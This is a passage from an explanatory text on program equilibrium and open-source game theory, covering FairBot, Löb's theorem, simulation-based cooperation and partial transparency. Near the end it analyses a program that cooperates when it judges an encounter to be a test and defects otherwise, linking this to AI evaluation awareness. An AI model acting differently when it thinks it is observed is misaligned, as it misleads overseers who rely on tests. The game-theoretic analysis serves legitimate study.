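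FairBot can look for such proofs because we can encode a program's text as a number and describe what the program does in the language of arithmetic. We can then prove many facts about programs from the usual axioms of arithmetic. For example, it is easy to prove that CooperateBot, which always cooperates, will cooperate with FairBot. DefectBot always defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and FairBot defects against it.

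Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Ann's copy cooperates only if it can prove that Bob's will, and Bob's cooperates only if it can prove that Ann's will. Each proof seems to depend on the other, so we might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% predicted defection.

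### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ *P* for "the axioms prove *P*", and □*P* for the statement, inside arithmetic, that a proof of *P* exists. The theorem is

if ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then ⊢ *P*.

In words, if the axioms prove that *P* is true provided it is provable, then they also prove *P* itself.

This is surprising because "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" seems safe to say about any statement. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If the axioms proved that the hypothesis is true provided it is provable, they would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if it is false. So the axioms can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only for statements they already prove.

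For FairBot the theorem is good news. Let *C* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. FairBot cooperates with its copy exactly when a proof of *C* exists, because that is how its code works.
2. Anyone can prove this by reading the code. In particular, ⊢ (□*C* → *C*).
3. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ *C*.
4. A proof of *C* therefore exists. Both copies find it and cooperate.

The second step doesn't assume that a proof of *C* exists. It only says what FairBot would do if there were one.

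The proof of Löb's theorem addresses this circularity by using a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct in arithmetic. Let *S* be the sentence "if *S* is provable, then *C*".

1. Suppose *S* is provable. Then it is also provable that *S* is provable, since a proof is something the axioms can check. Putting this together with what *S* says gives a proof of *C*.
2. If *C* is provable, then *C* is true, as FairBot's code guarantees.
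3. So if *S* is provable, then *C* is true. But this is exactly what *S* says, so we have just proved *S*.
4. Since *S* is provable, *C* follows.

Neither program has to wait for the other, and the proof doesn't need an endless chain in which Ann's program proves that Bob's proves that Ann's proves something.

The two programs don't have to be copies either. Let *A* be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and *B* the statement that Bob's cooperates with Ann's. The code gives □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*, so if "*A* and *B*" is provable, both are true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of both. The players can use different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues add that the programs can even use different axioms, as long as they share a strong enough core. Vladimir Slepnev, who described the number game between Ann and Bob, was the first to find that two FairBots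 cooperate.

### Why looking for defection backfires

Ann might instead prefer a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Critch and colleagues call it CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and others call it CupodBot. It never exploits a program that cooperates, because it defects only against programs that provably defect.

But two CupodBots defect against each other. Let *D* be the statement "CupodBot defects against CupodBot". *D* is true exactly when it is provable, so ⊢ (□*D* → *D*), and Löb's theorem gives a proof of *D*. Both copies find the proof, and each player gets 1 instead of 3.

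The same argument doesn't show that two FairBots defect, because FairBot responds only to proofs of cooperation. If two programs are each written to match a particular action when they find a proof that the other will take it, Löb's theorem implies that both take that action.

Critch and colleagues suggest that a human organisation should adopt a rule like FairBot's before it reveals its inner workings. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they then reveal how they work, each may become confident that the other will defect, and defect for that reason.

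### Giving nothing away

FairBot is unexploitable as long as its axioms prove only true statements. It cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate, so it never gets 0. A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, because if Ann submits FairBot, Bob can never get 4, and he gets 3 by submitting FairBot too.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake, and they warn against thinking of CooperateBot as a kind person. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put him in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, by not mutating, whatever he does, and nobody thinks he should cooperate in return by infecting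 his friends.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table gives the payoffs when the programs have unlimited time, with the row player's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
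|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for its second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists. This requires proving that the axioms of arithmetic are free of contradiction, since contradictory axioms would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. The axioms can't prove their own consistency, so PrudentBot adds it as an extra axiom. It can then prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and by Löb's theorem PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other.

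A simpler program, which chooses its move using only what it can prove about its opponent's move against it, can't defect against CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does, so the program has the same information about both and cooperates with both. To distinguish them, it must also check what its opponent does against another program.

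No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot does badly against TrollBot because it defects against DefectBot to avoid being exploited. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they found no satisfactory definition of "best" that excludes such opponents.

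### Programs with limited time

A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Critch studied a version of FairBot that looks only for proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. If *k* is 10, this FairBot defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than 10 characters.

A limit seems to rule out cooperation between two FairBots. If each proof had to contain a proof about the other program, which had to contain another proof, and so on, nothing would fit in *k* characters. But the self-referring sentence avoids this regress, and Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem. In simplified form, let *P*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most *k* characters". If the axioms prove that

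□ₖ*P*(*k*) → *P*(*k*) for every *k* above some number,

then they also prove *P*(*k*) for every *k* above some possibly larger number.

The programs still cooperate because a single proof of fixed length covers all these values of *k*. To apply it to their own limit, they only have to write in the value of *k*, which adds a length that depends on how many digits *k* has. Suppose the general proof took a million characters and each digit of *k* added a thousand. With a limit of ten million, which has eight digits, the proof would take 1,008,000 characters, and both programs would find it.

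The two programs can have different code and different limits on proof length. Critch proved that any two programs cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, as long as both limits are large enough and each program allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

Finding the proof could still take far too long. If a program tries every possible text in alphabetical order, its search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter. Two programs that both start with the known proof that FairBots cooperate could check it and finish in a fraction of a second. One of the ten problems they left open was whether FairBot could run on an ordinary computer with existing proof software, and how much the two versions could then differ.

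### More surprises

FairBot has to prove that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues also consider CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), which has to prove only the weaker claim that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. By the bounded theorem, CIMCIC cooperates with FairBot and with another CIMCIC, even though two CIMCICs might seem like two people who each say "I will if you will" and never start.

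Programs can also cooperate when their choices are slightly random. Suppose each program cooperates with probability 95% if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least 95%. Then both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

FairBot also gives other players a reason to write programs that are easy to prove things about. If Bob's program is so complicated that Ann's FairBot can't prove within her limit that it will cooperate, her program defects, even if his was going to cooperate. Bob may be able to find far longer proofs than Ann, but that doesn't help him, because her program stops searching at her limit. We saw the same reason for choosing a simple policy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the game has only one round.

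Critch and colleagues couldn't determine the outcome of some pairings of their programs. Löb's theorem applies to self-fulfilling prophecies, and in some pairings neither program seems to make such a prophecy. Critch and colleagues also asked whether FairBots would make legible cooperation spread through a population, and how to design programs for a game with a third action, "encroach", that is more tempting and more harmful than defecting.

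Games with several good outcomes also create a bargaining problem. Barasz and colleagues point out that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma don't solve it. In Chicken, for example, proofs won't determine who should swerve.

### FairBot against CupodBot

One of the ten problems was to work out what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Critch and colleagues guessed that FairBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they should take opposite actions. But Critch and colleagues noticed that this argument has a gap, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them in the rules of proof that the programs rely on.

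In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Colomban Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions alike. To the usual axioms of arithmetic, they add a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

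1. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. If we swap the actions in both players' programs, every search therefore succeeds or fails as before, and both programs take the opposite actions.
3. Swapping the actions in FairBot gives CupodBot, and swapping them in CupodBot gives FairBot. So the swapped game is the original game with the players listed in the other order.
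4. CupodBot must therefore do the opposite of whatever FairBot does.
5. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects. So FairBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and they get 4 and 0.

Unlike the results from Löb's theorem, this result holds for every limit *k*, however small. But it depends on the proof system. If the axioms explicitly defined "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 0, a proof and its mirror image might have different lengths, and one program's search could succeed while the other's failed.

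### A refuted example

Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in the earlier work by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program called DIMCID. DIMCID defects when it can prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues set an easy exercise about DIMCID playing against CooperateBot, and wrongly gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

DIMCID defects against everyone when its limit is large enough. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if DIMCID provably defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent will defect" is also provable, whatever the opponent does, and that proof makes DIMCID defect. Because a proof that DIMCID defects would lead it to defect, Löb's theorem implies that it does. Schwarz's objection to functional decision theory concerned a similar difficulty, since a program that uses ordinary logic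 can't sensibly work out what would follow from an action it provably won't take.

The table summarises the new results on the open problems, and what each depends on.

| Programs | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and CupodBot | FairBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | A proof system that treats the actions alike |
| DIMCID and any program | DIMCID defects | The bounded Löb theorem |
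| FairBot and DIMCID | Both defect | The bounded Löb theorem, and axioms that prove only truths |
| CupodBot and CIMCIC | Undecided between three outcomes | An open question about the length of proofs |
| PrudentBot with a limit, against FairBot or itself | Both cooperate or both defect | The same open question |

Duclaux and colleagues proved all these results for their own system, but only the first relies on the system's special symmetry. The arguments about DIMCID should work in any system that satisfies the bounded theorem.

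### Proving that a search failed

The last row of the table matters most for cooperation. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to programs with suitable limits, but Critch and colleagues were less sure. The difficulty is PrudentBot's second test, which requires a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. To find one, PrudentBot has to prove, within its own limit, that FairBot's search fails.

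A long enough proof always exists, because one can be built by checking every text up to FairBot's limit and showing that none is the proof FairBot is searching for. But nobody knows whether there is always one short enough for PrudentBot to find. Duclaux and colleagues show that we can't take this for granted. Their example is a program that searches, within its limit, for a proof that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make its conclusion false, so the search fails and the program defects. The consequences of a failed search therefore can't always be provable within the same limit, or the program would have found a proof that it defects.

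In their version, PrudentBot has the same limit for both tests. A much larger limit for the second test might solve the problem, as the extra axiom does for programs with unlimited time.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Because Lean checks the proofs, readers don't have to trust the agents, but they do have to trust the logic library that the project builds on and ten definitions, such as what counts as the length of a proof. Lean can't check whether the definitions match what the researchers meant. For a set of 12 programs, not including PrudentBot, the researchers settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings. The other nine depend on the open question about failed searches.

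### Can anyone prove much about a complicated program?

All these programs are a few lines long. The main objection to FairBot is that we can prove very little about how a large, complicated program will behave, especially a neural network with billions of parameters. Since FairBot defects whenever it finds no proof, two complicated programs that follow FairBot's rule would usually defect against each other, even if both players wanted to cooperate.

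Researchers in the field concede much of this. Barasz and colleagues say their theorems show that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical, and note that it might need a perfect exchange of code and enormous computations. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to connect their toy programs with large neural networks.

Critch and colleagues reply that proof is only one way to justify a belief. Their theorem requires an agent that can describe numbers and programs, derive some beliefs from others, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. They expect a highly general reasoner to have these abilities, whether or not it writes formal proofs. They illustrate this with two companies that have inspected each other's rules, culture and staff. Each tends to cooperate once convinced that the other will. The companies sign a document stating that both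 will cooperate and citing the inspection records as evidence. The document is circular and nobody can enforce it, but if both companies understand it, each has good reason to believe it.

So far this is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that Löb's argument works for beliefs an agent has learned from experience and holds with less than certainty. The random programs described above don't rely on such beliefs. Each has a proof of the other's probability of cooperating, even though their actions are uncertain.

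Replacing proof with belief also weakens the guarantee against exploitation. Suppose Ann cooperates whenever she has good evidence that Bob will, and this evidence is right nine times in ten. She averages 2.7, which is much better than the 1 she would get from mutual defection. But if Bob can work out what evidence misleads her, he can produce it every time, and then she gets 0 and he gets 4.

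## How can programs cooperate by simulating each other?

Anyone with a copy of a large neural network can run it to see how it acts, even if nobody can prove how it will act. Ann could therefore submit a program that runs Bob's program, gives it her own program as input, and copies the result. Her program would cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot without proving anything.

This works well if Ann publishes her program first. Bob then knows that hers will do whatever his does, so he should submit one that cooperates. But if both players submit this program, Ann's runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, and so on forever, so neither program ever acts. FairBot escapes this kind of loop thanks to Löb's theorem, but the theorem doesn't help a program that simply runs its opponent.

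### Sometimes cooperating without looking

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) gave a simple repair, known as ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability.

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* includes a version in five lines of Python.

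Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Ann's program probably runs Bob's, which probably runs Ann's again, but each run has a 5% chance of cooperating outright and ending the chain. Every chain eventually ends this way, and each earlier run in it then copies the cooperation, so both players always get 3.

If Bob submits a program that always defects, Ann's program cooperates with probability ε. He averages 4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε, or 1.15 in this case. This is less than 3 as long as ε is below 2/3. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help him either. If his program cooperates with probability *b*, hers cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*b*. He gets 3 whenever hers cooperates and an extra 1 whenever his defects, so he averages

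3(ε + (1 − ε)*b*) + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*b*.

While ε is below 2/3, this is highest when *b* is 1, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium.

The players' programs don't need to have the same text or even the same ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* explains that one player can use the naive program, which has ε = 0, because the other player's program will still end the chain of simulations.

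### How small should ε be?

Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so Ann averages 1 − ε against it instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes chains longer on average. Counting the first program, a chain contains an average of 1/ε programs, which is 20 when ε is 0.05 and 1,000 when ε is 0.001. With ε = 0.05, about 0.6% of chains contain more than 100 programs.

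In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan called this wasteful, because the programs go back and forth many times without achieving anything. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler (software that translates a program into instructions for a computer) could detect the pattern and choose the length of the chain at random without running it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the compiler could even determine that every chain between two such programs ends in cooperation, and skip the chain.

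### Tit for tat in a single round

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat. Cooperating without simulating the opponent corresponds to tit for tat's cooperation in the first round of a repeated game, and copying the simulated opponent's action corresponds to copying the opponent's last move.

Oesterheld extended the idea to other two-player games. A player chooses an opening action and a rule for responding to the opponent's last action. With probability ε, the program takes the opening action. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and applies the rule to the simulated action. He proved that such a program inherits properties of the repeated-game strategy defined by the opening action and the rule, including how far an opponent can exploit it.

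In Chicken, for example, Ann's program could swerve with probability ε and otherwise copy the move Bob's program makes. A program that always goes straight would get an average of only 4ε against it. If Bob submits the same program as Ann, both swerve and get 3, and neither can gain by switching as long as ε is at most ½.

But these programs can respond only to the other player's last action. They can't play "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, or "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its own last move if the other player cooperated and switches if not. Both would need more than one simulation, and running several can bring back the problem of programs that never finish.

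### What goes wrong with three players

Suppose Carol joins the game. Ann's program now needs to know what both Bob and Carol will do, so 95% of the time it runs both their programs. Each of those usually runs two more, and the average number of runs grows by a factor of 2(1 − ε) = 1.9 at each level. A run finishes if it acts without looking, or if both of the runs it starts finish. The probability *h* that it ever finishes therefore satisfies

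*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below ½, *h* is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% here. The programs would fail to finish about 95% of the time.

In some games, simulating one other player is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either gives everyone 1, herself included, or keeps 2 for herself. If all three cooperate, they get 3 each, and a lone defector gets 4. Suppose each program cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of the other two programs at random and copies its move. If Carol always defects and ε is 0.05, Ann's and Bob's programs each defect about 90% of the time, and Carol averages only 2.19. Cooperation is an equilibrium for any positive ε up to ⅓.

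This doesn't work if the players have to punish a specific person. In another game, Bob and Carol can each give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Ann can punish only by taking 3 from one of them and giving it to the other. If her program simulates Bob's and his defects, she can't tell whether Bob defected first, because his program may have been responding to a defection by Carol's in a simulation it ran.

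### Making all the simulations stop together

Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving each program a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. Suppose ε is 0.05 and Ann's list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02.

1. Ann's program finds the first number below ε. It is the fourth, so the program acts as if it were in round 4 of a repeated game.
2. It runs all three players' programs, including its own, on the part of the list that starts at 0.02. They act at once, without simulating anyone, and their actions make up round 1.
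3. It runs them on the list from 0.88 onwards to get round 2, and from 0.31 onwards to get round 3.
4. It looks at all three rounds and chooses its action.

Every simulation stops when it reaches 0.02, so none runs forever. Ann's program can now determine which program defected first, and it can play grim trigger or any other strategy for a repeated game. The simulated programs have no information about how many rounds come after theirs, so they can't detect that they are in a simulation.

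The runs still multiply from one level to the next, but most are duplicates. If the program stores its results, it needs only three different runs for each earlier round. With ε = 0.05 there are 19 earlier rounds on average, so it needs about 57 runs.

### Shared and private random numbers

If all the players' programs receive the same list, they have the same imaginary history. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows, as well as outcomes that need a shared coin. The only condition is that each player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff.

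However, the players must agree on a source of random numbers and on how to use it. If they choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still finish, but their behavior no longer matches a repeated game. The programs may also have to punish anyone who acts on private random numbers, even though others might consider doing so innocent.

Without a shared list, each program must run its simulations on its own private list. Ann's simulations then show what Bob's program might do, but not what it will do this time. Cooper and colleagues use an example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces to show why this matters. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. If only Ann grabs what she can, she gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but it takes two lawyers to enforce a fair split, which leaves everyone with 9.

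Suppose Ann's program uses its private numbers to grab 75% of the time. Bob's and Carol's simulations each show her grabbing 75% of the time, independently of each other and of whether she really grabs. If Bob and Carol each respond to a simulated grab by hiring a lawyer, they both hire one only 56% of the time, and Ann averages 10.75. If they respond by grabbing instead, she averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than what she would get by cooperating.

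Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program can solve this problem with private random numbers. By their definition, a simulation-based program uses the others' programs only by running them, and runs them only against the submitted programs or other simulation-based ones. Without the last condition, Ann's program could run Bob's against programs that compare texts, and its behavior could again depend on spelling. The proof also excludes programs that punish others by never finishing.

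Private numbers are enough when each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, as in the game where Ann can take 3 from Bob or Carol. Bob gains 5 by defecting, but he loses 6 if Ann takes 3 from him and Carol defects in return. Ann and Carol each catch him with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so his expected loss is at least 6(1 − ε). This is more than 5 if ε is below 1/6, so he has no reason to defect.

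Programs can also do better by taking different roles. Suppose Ann has $3 that she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, the money doubles, and he can return $4 or keep the $6. Bob submits a program that simply returns $4. Ann's program runs Bob's program twice with different random numbers, and sends the $3 only if his program returns $4 both times.

If Ann ran Bob's program only once, Bob could gain by cheating. If his program cheated with probability *g*, he would average (1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*), which is $2.25 when *g* is ¼, compared with $2 for being honest. With two runs he averages (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*) = 2 − 6*g*² + 4*g*³, which is never more than $2. Ann can safely run his program twice because it doesn't run hers.

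### Paying to simulate someone

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. In its main example, Ann is considering letting an AI system from Bob's company manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Ann and Bob split. If it defects, Bob takes the whole $150,000. Bob shares enough of the code that Ann can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the AI will do. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, Ann's first.

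| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann trusts it without checking** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Ann walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann simulates it first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Ann couldn't simulate the AI, it would defect too often in equilibrium for her to trust it, and she would walk away. Simulation creates a better equilibrium, in which the AI defects 7% of the time. Ann simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. Each simulation costs her $7,000, which is exactly what a 7% chance of avoiding a $100,000 loss is worth. Defecting succeeds one time in six, so it gets Bob $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. Ann averages $16,250 and Bob $25,000, instead of nothing. But there is still an equilibrium in which the AI usually defects and Ann walks away.

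If simulation were cheaper, the AI would defect less often. If it cost $1,000, for example, the AI would defect 1% of the time and Ann would average $23,750. Ann wouldn't simulate more often, because how often she simulates depends only on Bob's payoffs.

Bob gains from being open to simulation because it makes his AI's good behavior believable. Kovařík and colleagues study games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if Bob could visibly commit to an action first. They prove that, except in games with certain ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if it takes few enough resources.

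In a zero-sum game, by contrast, being simulated can only hurt Bob. If Ann could see his coin in matching pennies for less than 1 per round, she could pay every time and always win. Simulation can even hurt both players. Suppose Ann and Bob could each earn 100 from a joint project, after which Bob would protect his share with a password. If Ann can cheaply simulate his choice of password, she will steal the money, so he refuses to join the project.

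The player who simulates can also be the only one to lose. If someone subsidised simulation in Chicken, Ann would always simulate Bob before choosing. That would make Bob the leader, just as his forecasts made Ann the leader in the number game, and Ann would have to swerve.

These results assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate and reveals even the result of any random choice the AI makes. They also assume that Bob uses the code he has shared and that the AI can't tell a simulation from the real interaction. Kovařík and colleagues expect that AI systems may get better at telling the difference as they become more capable.

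### Simulation compared with proof

FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot both respond to what the other program does, so an extra space in its code doesn't affect either. The table shows how ε-grounded FairBot does against other programs when ε is 0.05.

| Opponent | ε-grounded FairBot gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| CliqueBot | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 |
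| PrudentBot, original test | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| PrudentBot, relaxed test | 3 | 3 |

A program that simulates its opponent, such as ε-grounded FairBot, can cooperate with a proof-based program such as FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot does too, either outright or by copying FairBot's move. A proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

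PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* relaxes the test to require only that a program defect against DefectBot with some minimum probability. The two programs then cooperate if that minimum is at most 1 − ε, or 95% here.

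Two FairBots need only one proof of fixed length, while two ε-grounded FairBots need more runs as ε gets smaller. But simulation may be the only option against a complicated opponent. If Bob's program is a large neural network that doesn't simulate Ann's program, ε-grounded FairBot runs it at most once, whereas FairBot might never find a proof about it.

Neither FairBot nor ε-grounded FairBot takes advantage of CooperateBot. Ideally, Ann's program would check whether Bob's would still cooperate if hers defected. But as Filan pointed out, it isn't clear what Ann's program should simulate to find this out. A program that defects would be a different program from Ann's, and Bob's program might respond to it differently. Ann could add a special test for programs that never use their opponent's code, though Oesterheld finds such tests unsatisfying.

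Oesterheld also doubts that exploiting CooperateBot is always wise. Bob might choose at random between CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that tests for cooperation with the second, and so on. If Ann's program defects against CooperateBot, it gains when Bob picks CooperateBot but loses when he picks the second program. In an open tournament, Oesterheld would expect perhaps 30% of the entries to be fundamentally broken, and he would mostly try to exploit programs that always cooperate. He would be more suspicious if he knew that an expert on program equilibrium had submitted one.

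## What remains when agents can only partly read each other?

In a program game, each program has the other's exact source code. But most AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers called weights, and their owners often keep the weights secret. Even if Bob shared all of his system's weights, Ann's system couldn't read them like a list of rules.

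Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why one network can't just take another's weights as its input. Ann's network would have to be big enough to take in every weight in Bob's. His would then have to grow to take in hers, and so on. The weights are also a poor guide to behaviour, because networks with very different weights can behave alike. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. A program that compared weights as CliqueBot compares text would therefore reject most of the programs it could safely cooperate with.

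Ann could still simulate Bob's system if she had its weights, but often she has less than that. She may only be able to send questions to a system on Bob's computers, or she may know only which company made it.

### Beliefs instead of source code

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* includes a model of such situations. Both players choose from the same finite list of programs. Ann's program doesn't receive Bob's code, but a belief, which assigns a probability to each program he might have submitted. Write τ₁(*p*₂) for the belief that Ann's program receives when Bob submits *p*₂, and τ₂(*p*₁) for the belief that his receives when she submits *p*₁. Player *i*'s payoff is then

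*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *u*ᵢ(*p*₁(τ₁(*p*₂)), *p*₂(τ₂(*p*₁))).

Under full transparency, Ann always assigns probability 1 to the program Bob submitted. With no transparency, her belief is the same whatever he submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game. If Ann knows only which company made Bob's program, she might consider each of that company's programs equally likely.

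A belief can be vague, but it isn't noisy like the reports in Bagwell's game, because the same program always produces the same belief. Bob can therefore work out in advance which programs will look the same to Ann.

### When information makes no difference

Suppose Ann and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma through programs, and each program can detect only which company made the other. Companies X and Y each sell many programs, including one that always defects. Ann and Bob both buy a program from X that cooperates with anything made by X. This isn't an equilibrium, because Bob can gain by switching to X's program that always defects. Ann's program still cooperates, since X made Bob's new program too, so Bob's payoff rises from 3 to 4.

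Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if such a switch is always possible. More exactly, for any program that Bob might submit, any belief that it might receive, and any action, there must be another program that takes this action on receiving this belief and looks the same to Ann's program as the original did. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only possible outcomes are the base game's own equilibria. The theorem covers equilibria in which nobody randomises.

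1. Take any equilibrium of the program game, and suppose that Bob's action in it is not a best response to Ann's.
2. Bob has another program that would take the best response and look the same to Ann's program.
3. Ann's program would receive the same belief as before and so take the same action. Bob would do better by switching, so the original programs were not in equilibrium.

Conversely, every such equilibrium of the base game remains possible, as it does under full transparency.

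In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, no matter how much the programs learn about each other's makers. Mutual defection also follows if only one player has undetectable deviations. If Bob has them, he defects in every equilibrium of this kind, and Ann then defects too, because that gets her 1 instead of 0. In Chicken, if both players have undetectable deviations, they can no longer both swerve, and one must go straight while the other swerves.

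The company's name would be useful if X sold only one program, which cooperated with its own copies and defected against everything else. To defect against Ann, Bob would have to buy from another company, and her program would detect the different name. Information about Bob's program is useful if he can't change how the program behaves without changing the information Ann's program receives. A single word can meet this condition even when a much longer description does not.

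### Tests that a program can recognise

Ann might try to learn about Bob's program by testing it, but if she sees only its responses to certain test inputs, Bob can change its response to any other input without her noticing. Duclaux and colleagues use this as an example of an undetectable deviation. Testing can deter Bob from making such changes only if his program can't distinguish the real game's inputs from test inputs. They compare the ability to make this distinction to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise that they are being tested.

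Bob can gain by cheating even if his program recognises tests imperfectly. Suppose Ann runs the program once and cooperates in the real game if it cooperated in the test. The program classifies each encounter as a test or the real game, and is right with probability *a* in both cases. It cooperates if it classifies the encounter as a test and defects otherwise. It passes the test with probability *a*, which gets Bob 3 from Ann's cooperation, and it defects in the real game with probability *a*, which gains him 1. He averages 4*a*, compared with 3 for a program that always cooperates, so cheating gets him more if *a* is above 75%.

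If Ann runs ten tests and cooperates only if the program passes them all, Bob's average payoff is 3*a*¹⁰ + *a*, and he gains by cheating only if *a* is more than about 96%. This assumes that the program guesses independently each time. If all ten tests share the same giveaway, a program that spots it once will spot it every time, and the extra nine tests don't help Ann.

### An experiment with eight programs

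Most real cases lie between full transparency and useless information. To study them, Duclaux and colleagues calculated what happens when players choose from eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each payoff was 1 lower than in our table, which doesn't affect the players' choices.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate |
| DefectBot | Always defect |
| FairBot | Cooperate only with a proof that the opponent cooperates |
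| CupodBot | Defect only with a proof that the opponent defects |
| TitForTatBot | Do what the opponent would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Do the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperate if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defect if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it would cooperate with CooperateBot, or with a program that copies its move |

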